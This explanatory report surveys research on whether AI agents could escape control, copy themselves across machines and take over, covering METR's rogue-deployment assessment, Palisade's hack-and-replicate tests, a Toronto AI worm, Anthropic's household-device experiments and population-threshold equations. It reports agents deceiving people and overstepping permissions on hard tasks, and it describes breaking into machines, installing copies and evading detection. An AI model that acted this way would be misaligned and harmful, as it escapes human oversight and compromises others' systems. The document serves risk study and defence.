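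Philosophers have also disputed the claim that natural selection would turn AI systems against people. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich respond to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that evolution would give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. They find his argument "not compelling as it stands", because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Selection also requires variation. A thousand identical copies of one set of weights would vary very little, although copies that rewrote their own instructions or trained themselves further would vary more. Segerie's argument therefore applies much less to systems that can only copy themselves than to systems that can adapt.

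Some of the disagreement came from using tests of autonomous replication for two different purposes. The critic in the thread said that researchers had introduced replication mainly as a benchmark, because it is fairly easy to measure and tends to go along with other dangerous abilities. Another participant agreed that escape alone wasn't a compelling threat, but thought that ruling out replication would put a rough upper limit on the danger, since a system that can't replicate probably can't do several worse things either.

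### Why a misaligned system might do more harm by staying

A misaligned system inside an AI company already has much of what an escaped system would need to find. The company pays for its computing power and electricity, routinely starts new copies of it, and may ask it to write code for its successor. By escaping, the system would lose all this but get away from the people who could most easily switch it off. Whether escape would be worthwhile depends on how closely the company is watching.

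The best evidence on what AI systems inside companies could do comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR asked whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defined as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Such a deployment could run entirely on a company's own machines, so the agents would not have to escape.

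Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and the unedited reasoning they write before answering. Each company also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used them, how it monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR combined this with its own tests and public evidence. It wrote a private report for each company, then a public one once the companies agreed which private facts it could disclose.

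METR organised the evidence as an investigator might, under means, motive and opportunity:

- **Means.** In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR says that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating opponents.
- **Motive.** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or went beyond what they had permission to do, in order to finish the task or seem to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.
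- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but it varied in quality.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this to change considerably within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

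These findings give some support to both sides. The agents' weaknesses were in exactly the skills needed to hide and survive, which fits the case for containment. But unauthorised agents could plausibly start running without first escaping from anywhere, as people worried about internal systems would expect. The findings also weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments. They expected organisations to reject systems that misread instructions, because such systems would fail early tests in less important jobs. By early 2026 the four companies were giving agents significant engineering work although the agents often overstepped, so apparently people will keep a system whose behaviour they dislike if it is useful enough.

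The same evidence counts against the claim that agents misbehave only because nobody specified their limits. METR rated incidents partly by how far the agent had *knowingly* gone beyond the user's intended boundaries. Stating a limit is therefore not enough. Developers would also have to enforce it with controls that don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

METR disclosed weaknesses in the exercise. A company could leave without anyone finding out, any time before it approved its private information for the report. Companies could remove or anonymise non-public facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. Its staff sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly established nor especially relevant, and they avoided inviting comparisons between companies. They acknowledged that needing good relations with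 the companies had affected these choices. However, no company had the right to approve the public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. The assessment covers four companies during one month, so it provides little evidence about other developers or the more capable models that followed.

### Losing control without an escape

People could also lose control even if no AI system hides, disobeys or leaves its developer. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over people's work, institutions need people less, and people lose some of their influence over them. Each company or government may have good reasons to hand a little more work to AI, especially if its rivals are doing so. Eventually people might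 still vote and own shares but be unable to change important outcomes.

A comment under Segerie's post describes how this might begin. A company rents computers, sells the work of its AI agents and spends the profit on more computers. It lets the agents learn from their results, then has them set up new copies because that saves time. At each stage somebody can still turn the agents off. The commenter found this slightly less alarming than escape because a legally responsible company remains in charge, but also more alarming because there is no obvious point at which people would decide to stop.

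Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about this too. They expect controlling AI systems to make up a growing share of human work, and they think companies will want this control because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They still expect AI to worsen inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power, and consider these risks more important than catastrophic misalignment if AI is a normal technology. But they think such harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

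AI systems' mistakes can keep people in charge only as long as the systems keep making them. If the systems became more reliable than their supervisors, companies would have less reason to pay the supervisors. Losing influence would leave people vulnerable, but extinction would also require something to make the institutions around them act in ways that kill them.

### What would change people's minds

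*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes an attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute to find out why people disagree so much about AI risk. The institute brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, and two specialists. The 11 worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Both groups read, argued and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100.

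The two groups hardly converged. The median sceptic moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone doesn't explain the gap. They also agreed about much of the technology. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But asked when AI would displace people as the main force determining the future, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

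Theoretical arguments usually did not persuade the sceptics, who wanted real-world demonstrations. The questions most likely to change their minds were about AI systems seeking power in harmful ways and the development of lethal technologies. The worried group cared more about whether research on alignment, which tries to give AI systems the intended aims, was succeeding. Evidence that would change one group's views often would not affect the other's.

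One of the strongest shared cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as replicating autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if it did, and the worried group would worry less if it didn't, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. The institute expected that resolving one of its top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point.

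The two groups' estimates are so far apart that few findings would make them agree. The median sceptic's 0.12% chance of catastrophe is odds of about 1 to 832, and the worried group's 20% is odds of 1 to 4. To move the median sceptic to 20%, evidence would have to be about 208 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that was not. A finding ten times as likely would raise 0.12% to only about 1.2%, and two independent findings of that strength would raise it to about 11%.

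A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that the worried group had to rely on long theoretical arguments because it was predicting something unprecedented. Another replied that such arguments usually turn out to be wrong, and that failing to persuade good forecasters was a very bad sign. Both have a point, because a record of predicting elections and wars is valuable, but nobody has a record of predicting what happens after people build systems more capable than themselves. The study's sample was also tiny, and the organisers selected the groups because they disagreed.

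Since 2023, some of the evidence the sceptics asked for has begun to appear. METR's finding in early 2026 comes close to the shared crux but doesn't settle it, because METR was assessing agents inside companies and found that they could plausibly start an unauthorised deployment but couldn't protect it from a determined shutdown. "Avoiding shutdown" is also vague. It could mean renting a new server whenever somebody closes an account, or surviving for months inside a well-defended network, which would be much harder. The July attack on Hugging Face should count for more with sceptics than another theoretical argument, because it actually happened. But the agents were taking part in a hacking test, so the attack was weaker evidence that AI systems seek power of their own accord.

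### What each view predicts

The strongest evidence against the case for containment would be a capable system surviving for months on other people's machines while governments and companies tried to remove it. People who worry about systems inside companies could still be right, since those systems might be more dangerous. They would have to reconsider if escaped systems began to keep pace with the best models inside companies, or if companies reliably caught misaligned systems while others kept escaping. The table shows what each side would expect on the five questions. Some entries are inferences from their arguments, because few people have answered all five directly.

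| Question | If escape is a containable security problem | If the main danger lies inside companies or in gradual handover |
|---|---|---|
| Can it copy itself? | Smaller models may manage it. The strongest need hardware that few places have. | Perhaps, but a system in normal use doesn't need to, because its owner makes the copies. |
| Would the copies outnumber the losses? | Perhaps briefly, until defenders repair the flaws and shut off the money and machines. | A hidden population might survive on a small scale, but legal agents would multiply much faster. |
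| Would it try? | Mainly when training rewards it or developers fail to set and enforce limits. | It might, but a system seeking influence would often gain more by staying where people trust it. |
| Could it become more capable after escaping? | Only slowly, with little hardware and people looking for it. | It would fall behind the leading companies unless it could steal their work. |
| Could it kill everyone, or could people stop it late? | It could do very serious damage, but people would eventually stop it. | Moderately capable escaped systems probably could not kill everyone. People might find it harder to stop systems that run companies, research or government. |

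## Whether AI systems can copy themselves without help

To copy itself, an AI system has to rent or break into another machine, move its weights and harness there, and start the model. The new copy then has to do the same elsewhere.

By October 2026, agents had completed each of these stages in experiments, and sometimes all of them in a row. But the researchers had made the target machines easy to enter, and nobody was trying to stop the agents. In some of the best-known results, the agent installed a different model rather than a copy of the one it was running on.

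### The first tests, in 2024 and 2025

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI systems had crossed the "red line" of self-replication. They tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, which have about 70 billion weights each. According to Živě.cz's *AI se umí zduplikovat! Čínští vědci ověřili dva modely*, the researchers gave an agent access to a computer's command line and told it to replicate itself. It had to work out which files it consisted of, copy them, and start a second copy on the same computer or a connected one. Once, an agent restarted the computer to fix an apparent fault and shut itself down as a result.

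Llama copied itself in 50% of trials and Qwen in 90%, but SoylentNews reports that the researchers ran only ten trials. A 50% success rate in ten trials is compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 76%. The agents also had permission to use the machines involved, so the test did not measure whether they could break into one.

*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critical assessment on LessWrong, accepted that the agents could copy themselves to another file system and change their approach after errors, but noted that they did not technically meet METR's threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation. Kinniment and colleagues' definition, for example, also includes earning money and using it to get computing power.

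OpenAI and Google had reported that even their most advanced models could not copy themselves, but these weaker models did. This supports Kinniment and colleagues' warning that failing a test does not establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, at what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the parts of replication separately. Their benchmark, RepliBench, has 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining resources, copying weights out of a protected system, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running for a long time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models they tested. In 15 of the 20 families, it had a better than even chance of completing a task at least once in ten attempts.

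A model can meet that standard by succeeding in only about 6.7% of its attempts, if the attempts are independent. Counting the best of ten makes sense for an agent that can keep trying unnoticed, but less sense for one applying to a bank, which might close the account after the first suspicious application. The models had trouble with identity checks, which could stop an agent from renting machines honestly. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

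### From break-in to working copy

RepliBench could not show whether an agent able to do the parts separately could do them in sequence. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this in May 2026 in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers set up two closed environments on a server with graphics processors, the chips that run large models. One held the agent, and the other held a website with a single planted security flaw. They instructed the agent to break into the second environment, find login details there and install a complete working copy of a model. Nobody helped it after that. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

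Some agents refused the task, so the table gives the results both ways.

| Model that did the work | Model it installed | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
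| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

Leaving out refusals gives a better measure of ability. It also better shows what a criminal could do with an open-weight model, because further training can remove the refusals.

The Qwen models copied themselves, and the smaller one needs only a single graphics processor, which costs $1–2 an hour to rent. The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen's weights instead of their own, because the researchers had no access to the Claude and GPT weights. The 81% figure shows that Claude Opus 4.6 was good at breaking into a poorly secured machine and getting a model running there. To copy itself, it would also have needed to get its own weights out of Anthropic, which the experiment did not test.

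Over the year covered by the table, almost all of Claude's improvement was in the copying stage. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it moved the weights across in only eight and got a working copy in two. Claude Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs, moved the weights every time, and got a working copy in 29. Installing a model on a server is ordinary engineering work that companies want agents to do well, so this part of replication will probably keep getting easier even if no developer is trying to improve it.

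OpenAI's models also improved suddenly. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 failed in all 132 runs in which they did not refuse, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in a third of its runs. Air and colleagues also cite the UK institute's measurements, in which replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

### Whether a copy can make another copy

The Palisade team next tested whether the new copies could copy themselves in turn. They restarted successful copies of the larger Qwen model and gave each one a new target. The success rate was 19% on the first machine, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. If the three steps were independent, all three would succeed about once in 900 attempts.

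The copies took full control of the second and third targets more often than the original took control of the first, so they weren't getting worse at breaking in. Most of the failures came while they were trying to move and start the model. An agent that could try again after a failure would also succeed much more often than once in 900 tries.

The smaller Qwen model copied itself in an uninterrupted chain across machines that the team had rented in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave one instruction to the agent on the first machine. It broke into the second, installed a copy of itself and passed on the instruction, and the copies did the same on the third and fourth machines. Each target had a different security flaw. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the team ended the experiment. This single demonstration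 proves that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

The conditions were very favourable to the agents. The flaws were easy to exploit, and the targets had none of the usual protections, such as firewalls or software that detects intruders. The websites stored login details where real ones rarely do. The agents also knew the name of their target, which always had suitable graphics processors and enough disk space. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding a machine with this hardware that is reachable from the internet and insecure enough to break into.

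Outside specialists made similar points in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Jeff Watkins, the chief AI officer of a consultancy, said the agents had carried out a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. Like Thickstun, he thought the most capable models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, currently need too much hardware to spread this way.

The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, and specialists who spoke to Live Science agreed with O'Reilly that moving that much data through a company's network would look suspicious. But some of Palisade's agents found the model publicly available on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there instead of copying it from the first machine. The researchers add that organisations working on AI often move large models around. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while companies took a median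 of ten days to detect an intruder, according to a security report the researchers cite.

That comparison probably makes detection look harder than it would be, since these agents were not as quiet as many intruders are. A sudden download of 119 gigabytes, followed by hours of heavy computing, would stand out at a hospital or a law firm. It would be much less noticeable at a company that trains models, where an agent would also be most likely to find the hardware it needed.

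### A worm on a simulated company network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested an AI-driven worm that had to find its own targets. The team, led from the University of Toronto, released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smaller connected devices. The machines ran many different versions of Linux and Windows. The worm started on one machine with no information about the others. An open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on one high-end graphics processor, chose what the worm tried.

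The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening. On average, the worm gained administrator access to 23.1 of the 33 machines and started a copy on 20.4. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. The worm sometimes rewrote its own code, so the researchers did not rely only on its logs and also checked each machine directly for a running copy.

Only 44% of attack attempts gained administrator access. The rest failed mostly because the model chose a sensible attack but made mistakes in the code. The worm still spread widely because its copies shared stolen passwords and retried machines that other copies had failed to break into. If people had been watching the network, each failure would have given them a chance to notice the worm.

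Most of the copies consisted only of the harness and sent prompts to a model on another machine, because only five of the 33 machines counted as having a graphics processor. This arrangement lets a worm run on devices too weak to run a model. However, all the copies would stop working if defenders shut down every machine running a model.

In the 15 main runs, the model ran on a shared pool of processors that the researchers provided to stand in for machines the worm would have captured earlier. In a separate test, the worm installed the model on a new machine in 22 of 32 attempts. The worm could therefore do each part, but the main runs did not show it surviving only on hardware it had captured during the experiment. The paper's claim that "self-sustaining" AI threats are no longer theoretical goes slightly beyond this evidence.

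The model also needed help from its harness to install the software a copy required. On its own it kept making mistakes, so the researchers wrote tools that handled most of the process, and the worm then managed to start a copy on 88% of the machines it had broken into. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what skilled people could release deliberately, but weaker evidence about whether a model that got loose by accident could work out how to spread.

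Guan and colleagues also tested whether the worm could use flaws that were not in its model's training data. They added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026. The worm could read published information about these flaws, which in some cases included instructions for exploiting them. It took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An organisation that is slow to install repairs would therefore be exposed to each newly published flaw until it installs the repair.

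Every machine on the network had at least one planted flaw, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The researchers deliberately gave the worm no way to hide, so a criminal's version might be stronger. They have withheld the code and some of the method to avoid helping attackers, and plan to let vetted researchers apply for access. The exact numbers are somewhat tentative until others have repeated the work.

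### Anthropic's experiments with household devices

The experiments at Palisade and Toronto ran their models on expensive processors. In a report of 12 October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic considered whether a system could spread through smart televisions, ovens and other cheap devices. Its researchers wrote that small models might be "months away" from being able to do so. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes them as saying "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

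The report combined three separate experiments. In the first, the team connected 15 unbranded Android TV boxes, costing about $55 each, and split Google's Gemma 4 26B model between them. No single box had enough memory for the whole model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or one about every two and a half seconds.

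In the second, an agent using the 9B version of Qwen3.5 had to get a model running on nine types of hardware, from small circuit boards to large servers, and succeeded on eight. volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that the agent's success rate at this task rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when it could read notes left by earlier copies. The model's weights did not change, but each copy started with more information than the last.

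The third experiment tested whether an agent could spread across a network of eight simulated Android devices. The agent started on one device and had to find the others, gain access to them, transfer files, start a model and continue spreading from there. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

Getting in was easy because the researchers had left a port open on every device, and it accepted commands without a password. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself called the result an "upper bound on real-world success". GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each simulated device. NDTV reported that GLM-5.2 "copied itself" across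 the network, but the more detailed account in Tom's Hardware contradicts this.

Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, which competes with Anthropic, thought the announcement made the work sound much more dramatic than it was. In a post quoted in Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026), he called it interesting engineering but not yet evidence that AI worms can spread in the real world. He is right that the experiments did not demonstrate this, because the model that could spread did not fit on the devices, and the models small enough for cheap hardware could not complete the process by themselves.

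volny.centrum.cz reports that some cheap TV boxes leave the factory with the same port open, and that the criminals behind Kimwolf, a botnet of more than two million devices, exploited it. This makes the open port a less serious objection to the result. Android normally protects this port in several ways, so the result applies much less to phones or certified televisions.

Speed is a bigger problem. Anthropic estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that at the TV boxes' speed the 9B model would need 28 to 51 hours to get a model running on a new device, and the 26B model would need 71 to 150 hours. An ordinary worm can start working within seconds on a device its author planned for.

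### What Michael Bailey disputes

Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech, has studied computer worms since the early 2000s and co-wrote a study of the Mirai botnet that Anthropic cites. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he said that self-replicating models were real and would arrive. But he doubted they would take the form Anthropic described and called the company's use of "self-replicating" somewhat of a misnomer.

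A conventional worm copies itself exactly onto each new machine and runs there. In Anthropic's experiments, one model ran in pieces across many devices, and another installed a different model remotely. Bailey expects a real AI botnet to put a small program on most devices that would take instructions from elsewhere in the network. The Toronto worm already works much like this.

Anthropic's researchers warned that a replicator would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point. But if most devices in a botnet only carried out instructions, defenders could do more damage by finding the smaller number of machines that ran the model. The botnet's owners could make that harder by running the model in many places, but they would then need more powerful machines, which are difficult to capture.

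Bailey also questioned how new the adaptability was. Mirai spread in 2016 through routers and cameras with several kinds of chip, although people had to prepare a version for each kind. An AI system could do that preparation itself. Bailey regards this as the new part, but he didn't think Anthropic had shown it "in a compelling way". The eight types of hardware are reasonable evidence that a small model can set up software on unfamiliar machines. It would be considerably harder to do so on a device the model had just broken into, with little memory and no permission to change the system.

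### How small a capable model could be

In Anthropic's spreading test, GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the sequence without direction from another model, and the others failed unless GLM-5.2 directed them, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic estimated that models of up to about 30 billion weights would reach the necessary level by the end of 2026. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that Anthropic expected small replicators carrying their own weights soon afterwards.

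Yet Palisade's 27B model had copied itself from server to server five months earlier. The models received very different kinds of help in the experiments, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

| Experiment | Model | Help it had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | The target's name, and a second agent to do the copying | A working copy in 33% of runs without refusals |
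| Guan and colleagues | An open-weight model that fits on one graphics processor | A harness built for the purpose, with tools for installing copies | Copies on 20.4 of 33 machines on average |
| Anthropic | Open-weight models of up to 30B | The option of asking a larger model, which they used badly | No complete sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed them |

The minimum size of a capable model therefore depends partly on the harness. Someone who released a system on purpose could write a good harness, so they might succeed with a smaller model than an accidental escape would require.

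Anthropic based its date on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one measure of general ability and so is only a rough guide to a particular skill. In Palisade's tests, Claude's success rate rose from 16% to 81% between models released three months apart, a larger jump than a smooth trend in general ability would have predicted. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have expected to become really worried around the summer of 2027, but that Anthropic might know things he didn't.

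A model with 30 billion weights or fewer would most clearly confirm the forecast by completing Anthropic's eight-device test without a larger model directing it. The same model would still have to run on devices as weak as the TV boxes, and get into ones whose owners had closed the port.

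## When a population of copies grows and when it dies out

Making one copy isn't enough to start an outbreak, because the owner of the new machine might wipe the copy within the hour, or the stolen account that pays for the machine might run out of money. The population grows only if the system makes copies faster than they disappear, so even a system that copies itself badly could spread if nobody removed its copies.

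In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) studied the balance between gains and losses with equations adapted from ecology. They count an AI system as a member of the population only once it is running and can help add more members, so weights on a stolen disk don't count. An agent that was already running counts if it joins, as some did in the July attack on Hugging Face. They kept the equations simple deliberately and don't offer them as precise predictions.

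### Agents that work alone

In the simplest case, each agent tries to add others without help from the rest. The calculation uses five quantities:

- *N* is the number of agents running.
- τ (tau) is the average time that one attempt to add agents takes.
- *q* is the chance that one agent's attempt succeeds.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of agents that a successful attempt adds.
- μ (mu) is the loss fraction, the share of running agents that disappear during one interval of length τ. Some run out of money or lose access to their machines, and defenders find others.

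During one interval the *N* agents make *N* attempts. On average *qN* of them succeed and add κ*qN* agents, while μ*N* agents disappear. The population therefore changes by

$$N(\kappa q-\mu)$$

agents per interval. It grows if *q* is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if *q* is smaller.

Suppose each agent makes one attempt to spread per interval, each success adds two agents, and 30% of agents disappear per interval. The population then breaks even when 15% of attempts succeed. If 10% succeed, a population of 100 gains 20 agents and loses 30, while a population of 1,000 gains 200 and loses 300. Both shrink by the same proportion, so starting with more agents doesn't prevent the decline. Luck matters more in a very small population, because a single agent that is good enough to spread may still disappear before its first success.

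The break-even rate could be very low if defenders are slow. For example, an agent might make one attempt an hour, with each success adding one copy. If defenders took ten days to find half of the copies, the population would lose only about 0.3% of its members each hour, and one success in about 350 attempts would replace them. Ten days is the median detection time in the security report that Air and colleagues cite. If defenders found half the copies within a day, an agent would have to succeed about once in 35 attempts. Each copy would also need a different suitable machine for each attempt, and finding enough machines might be harder than having enough time.

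### Agents that work together

Cooperation changes the result because a large group may succeed where a small one fails. Ecologists have known of similar effects in animals since at least 1932, when Allee and Bowen found that goldfish exposed to toxic silver survived longer in a group than alone. Some species show what ecologists call a strong Allee effect, in which a population below a certain size dies out and a larger one grows.

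To find out whether AI agents could have such a threshold, Crawley and Tanaka needed a formula for how success depends on numbers. They treated adding an agent as a search through many possible sequences of actions, only some of which work, and reasoned in three steps:

1. Each further step of the search multiplies the number of possible paths, so searching a little deeper takes much more work.
2. Each increase in depth solves the same fraction of the cases that the agents have not yet solved.
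3. Agents that divide the paths between them and share what they find can do work in proportion to their number.

Let *p*(*N*) be the chance that a joint attempt by *N* agents succeeds. If researchers have tested a group of size *N*<sub>ref</sub> and found a success rate of *p*<sub>ref</sub>, the three steps give

$$p(N)=1-(1-p_{\text{ref}})\left(\frac{N}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\beta}$$

Here β (beta) measures how much the agents gain by working together. When β is 0.035, doubling the group cuts its chance of failure by only about 2.4%. If 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, 32 would succeed about 12% of the time.

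They then assumed that a joint success adds κ new agents for every agent already in the population. As before, μ/κ is the break-even success rate, which they call *p*<sub>crit</sub>. Setting *p*(*N*) equal to it gives the critical population:

$$N_{\text{crit}}=N_{\text{ref}}\times\left[(1-p_{\text{ref}})\,/\,(1-p_{\text{crit}})\right]^{1/\beta}$$

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, break-even is 20%, and β is 0.035. The critical population is then

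$$16\times\left(\frac{0.90}{0.80}\right)^{1/0.035}\approx 463$$

A group of 400 such agents would be expected to shrink and a group of 500 to grow, even though each agent's capability is unchanged. If κ is smaller than μ, there is no threshold, because losses would exceed gains even if every attempt succeeded.

Growth just above the threshold would be slow. If a success adds one agent for every two already running, and a tenth of the agents disappear in each interval, a population of 1,000 would take about 47 intervals to double, or about two days if each interval lasted an hour.

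### How easily the threshold moves

The number 463 is very sensitive to the assumptions behind it. The table changes one at a time.

| Change to the example | Critical population |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Break-even success rises from 20% to 30% | About 21,000 |
| β doubles to 0.07 | About 86 |
| The group of 16 succeeds 15% of the time instead of 10% | About 90 |
| Useful work grows more slowly than the number of agents (as *N* to the power 0.72) | About 1,714 |
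| Useful work levels off because of a bottleneck, such as a shared message channel | About 550, or none if β is below about 0.026 |
| Too many agents get in one another's way | About 761, but populations above about 2,610 shrink again |

The second row is encouraging for defenders. They could raise the break-even rate from 20% to 30% by removing agents 50% faster, or by cutting by a third the number of agents that each success adds. Either would make the critical population about 45 times as large. Improvements in the agents can undo this just as quickly, so an estimate for one generation of AI models may be badly wrong for the next.

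If such thresholds exist, a test on a small group could be falsely reassuring. In the example, testers who tried 16 agents would correctly find that the group could not sustain itself, but 10,000 of the same agents would succeed about 28% of the time and multiply. OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents, according to Crawley and Tanaka, while it ran about 10,000 at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. The mathematics run doesn't show that the larger group could spread, because the task was different, but it explains why Crawley and Tanaka want companies to test larger populations gradually.

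The threshold also affects how well takedowns work. If each copy can sustain growth alone, removing 90% of them sets the population back only by the time the rest need to double a little more than three times. Agents that need each other to grow could be easier to defeat, because reducing 1,000 of them to 300 would leave a group too small to replace its losses. Cutting off their communications might do the same by splitting them into smaller groups. Segerie's worry that one survivor could restart the spread therefore applies mainly to agents that don't need each other. But 300 survivors that kept the passwords and methods of a larger group might do better than 300 new agents.

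### What the equations assume

Nobody has measured β for the relevant task, adding agents to a population. Crawley and Tanaka fitted it to OpenAI's results on two other tests, each with groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. On SEC-Bench Pro, where agents write working attacks on known software flaws, β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, it ranged from 0.113 to 0.328. With those values, the critical population in the example ranges from about 23 to about 1,800. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that three group sizes are too few to establish the shape of the curve. Other studies have found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents. One of them used up to 1,024 agents, but their task was reproducing software, not breaking into computers.

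The assumption that one success helps everybody may matter even more. In the example, 463 agents making one joint attempt succeed 20% of the time. If they split into 29 teams of 16, each attacking a different target, and the outcomes were independent, at least one team would succeed about 95% of the time. Working as one large group makes sense only if a joint success brings a correspondingly large reward.

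That could happen if the agents found a flaw in software that thousands of companies use, since every agent could then exploit it somewhere, but not if they stole the password to one server with room for 50 copies. If every success added 50 copies no matter how many agents took part, and 10% of agents disappeared per interval, the population could never stay above 500, and passing 463 would not lead to takeoff.

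The equations also describe an average, which can be misleading when the whole population depends on one attempt. Suppose a success multiplies the population by 1.4 and a failure multiplies it by 0.9. With one success in five attempts, the average over many imaginary populations stays constant, but a population that has one success and four failures ends up about 8% smaller. The average stays constant only because a few lucky populations become enormous. With these numbers, a typical population would need about 1,900 members instead of 463 to hold its size.

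The loss fraction probably wouldn't stay constant. A larger population attracts more attention, so its copies might be lost faster. Copies can also be lost all at once, for example when a software company fixes a flaw that every copy relies on, or when defenders find the few machines that run the model for all the others. But the copies that hide best survive longest, so if copies could change their own behaviour, the population might become harder to find over time.

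Growth also slows as targets run out. Crawley and Tanaka say the equations leave this out, but the Toronto experiment shows it on a small scale. The Executive Brief's *Free AI models can now write worms that spread through enterprise networks* reports that the worm took about five days to reach half of the 33 machines. By the end of the seventh day it had reached an average of 20.4, so it added only about four in the last two days, presumably because it had already reached the easier machines.

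The same experiment gives some reason to think that having more copies helps. Clark quotes the researchers as observing that single attacks were fragile but the worm became resilient by turning into a swarm. The researchers did not vary the starting population, though, so the experiment can't show whether there was a threshold.

### How earlier worms spread and how people stopped them

Past worms mostly fit the first, simpler case. A single copy could spread without help because the worm's author had already found a flaw, or a list of weak passwords, that gave it access to many machines. The main limits were how many vulnerable machines existed and how soon people fixed them.

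Robert Morris, then at Cornell University, released an early worm in 1988. According to Fast Feed, he meant to measure the size of the internet and lost control of the program. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another regardless, in case an administrator had set the machine to falsely report a copy. Machines filled up with copies and slowed to a halt. A common but rough estimate is that the worm reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet, most of them within a day. Programmers at several universities analyzed it and circulated repairs within a couple of days, while many sites disconnected from the network.

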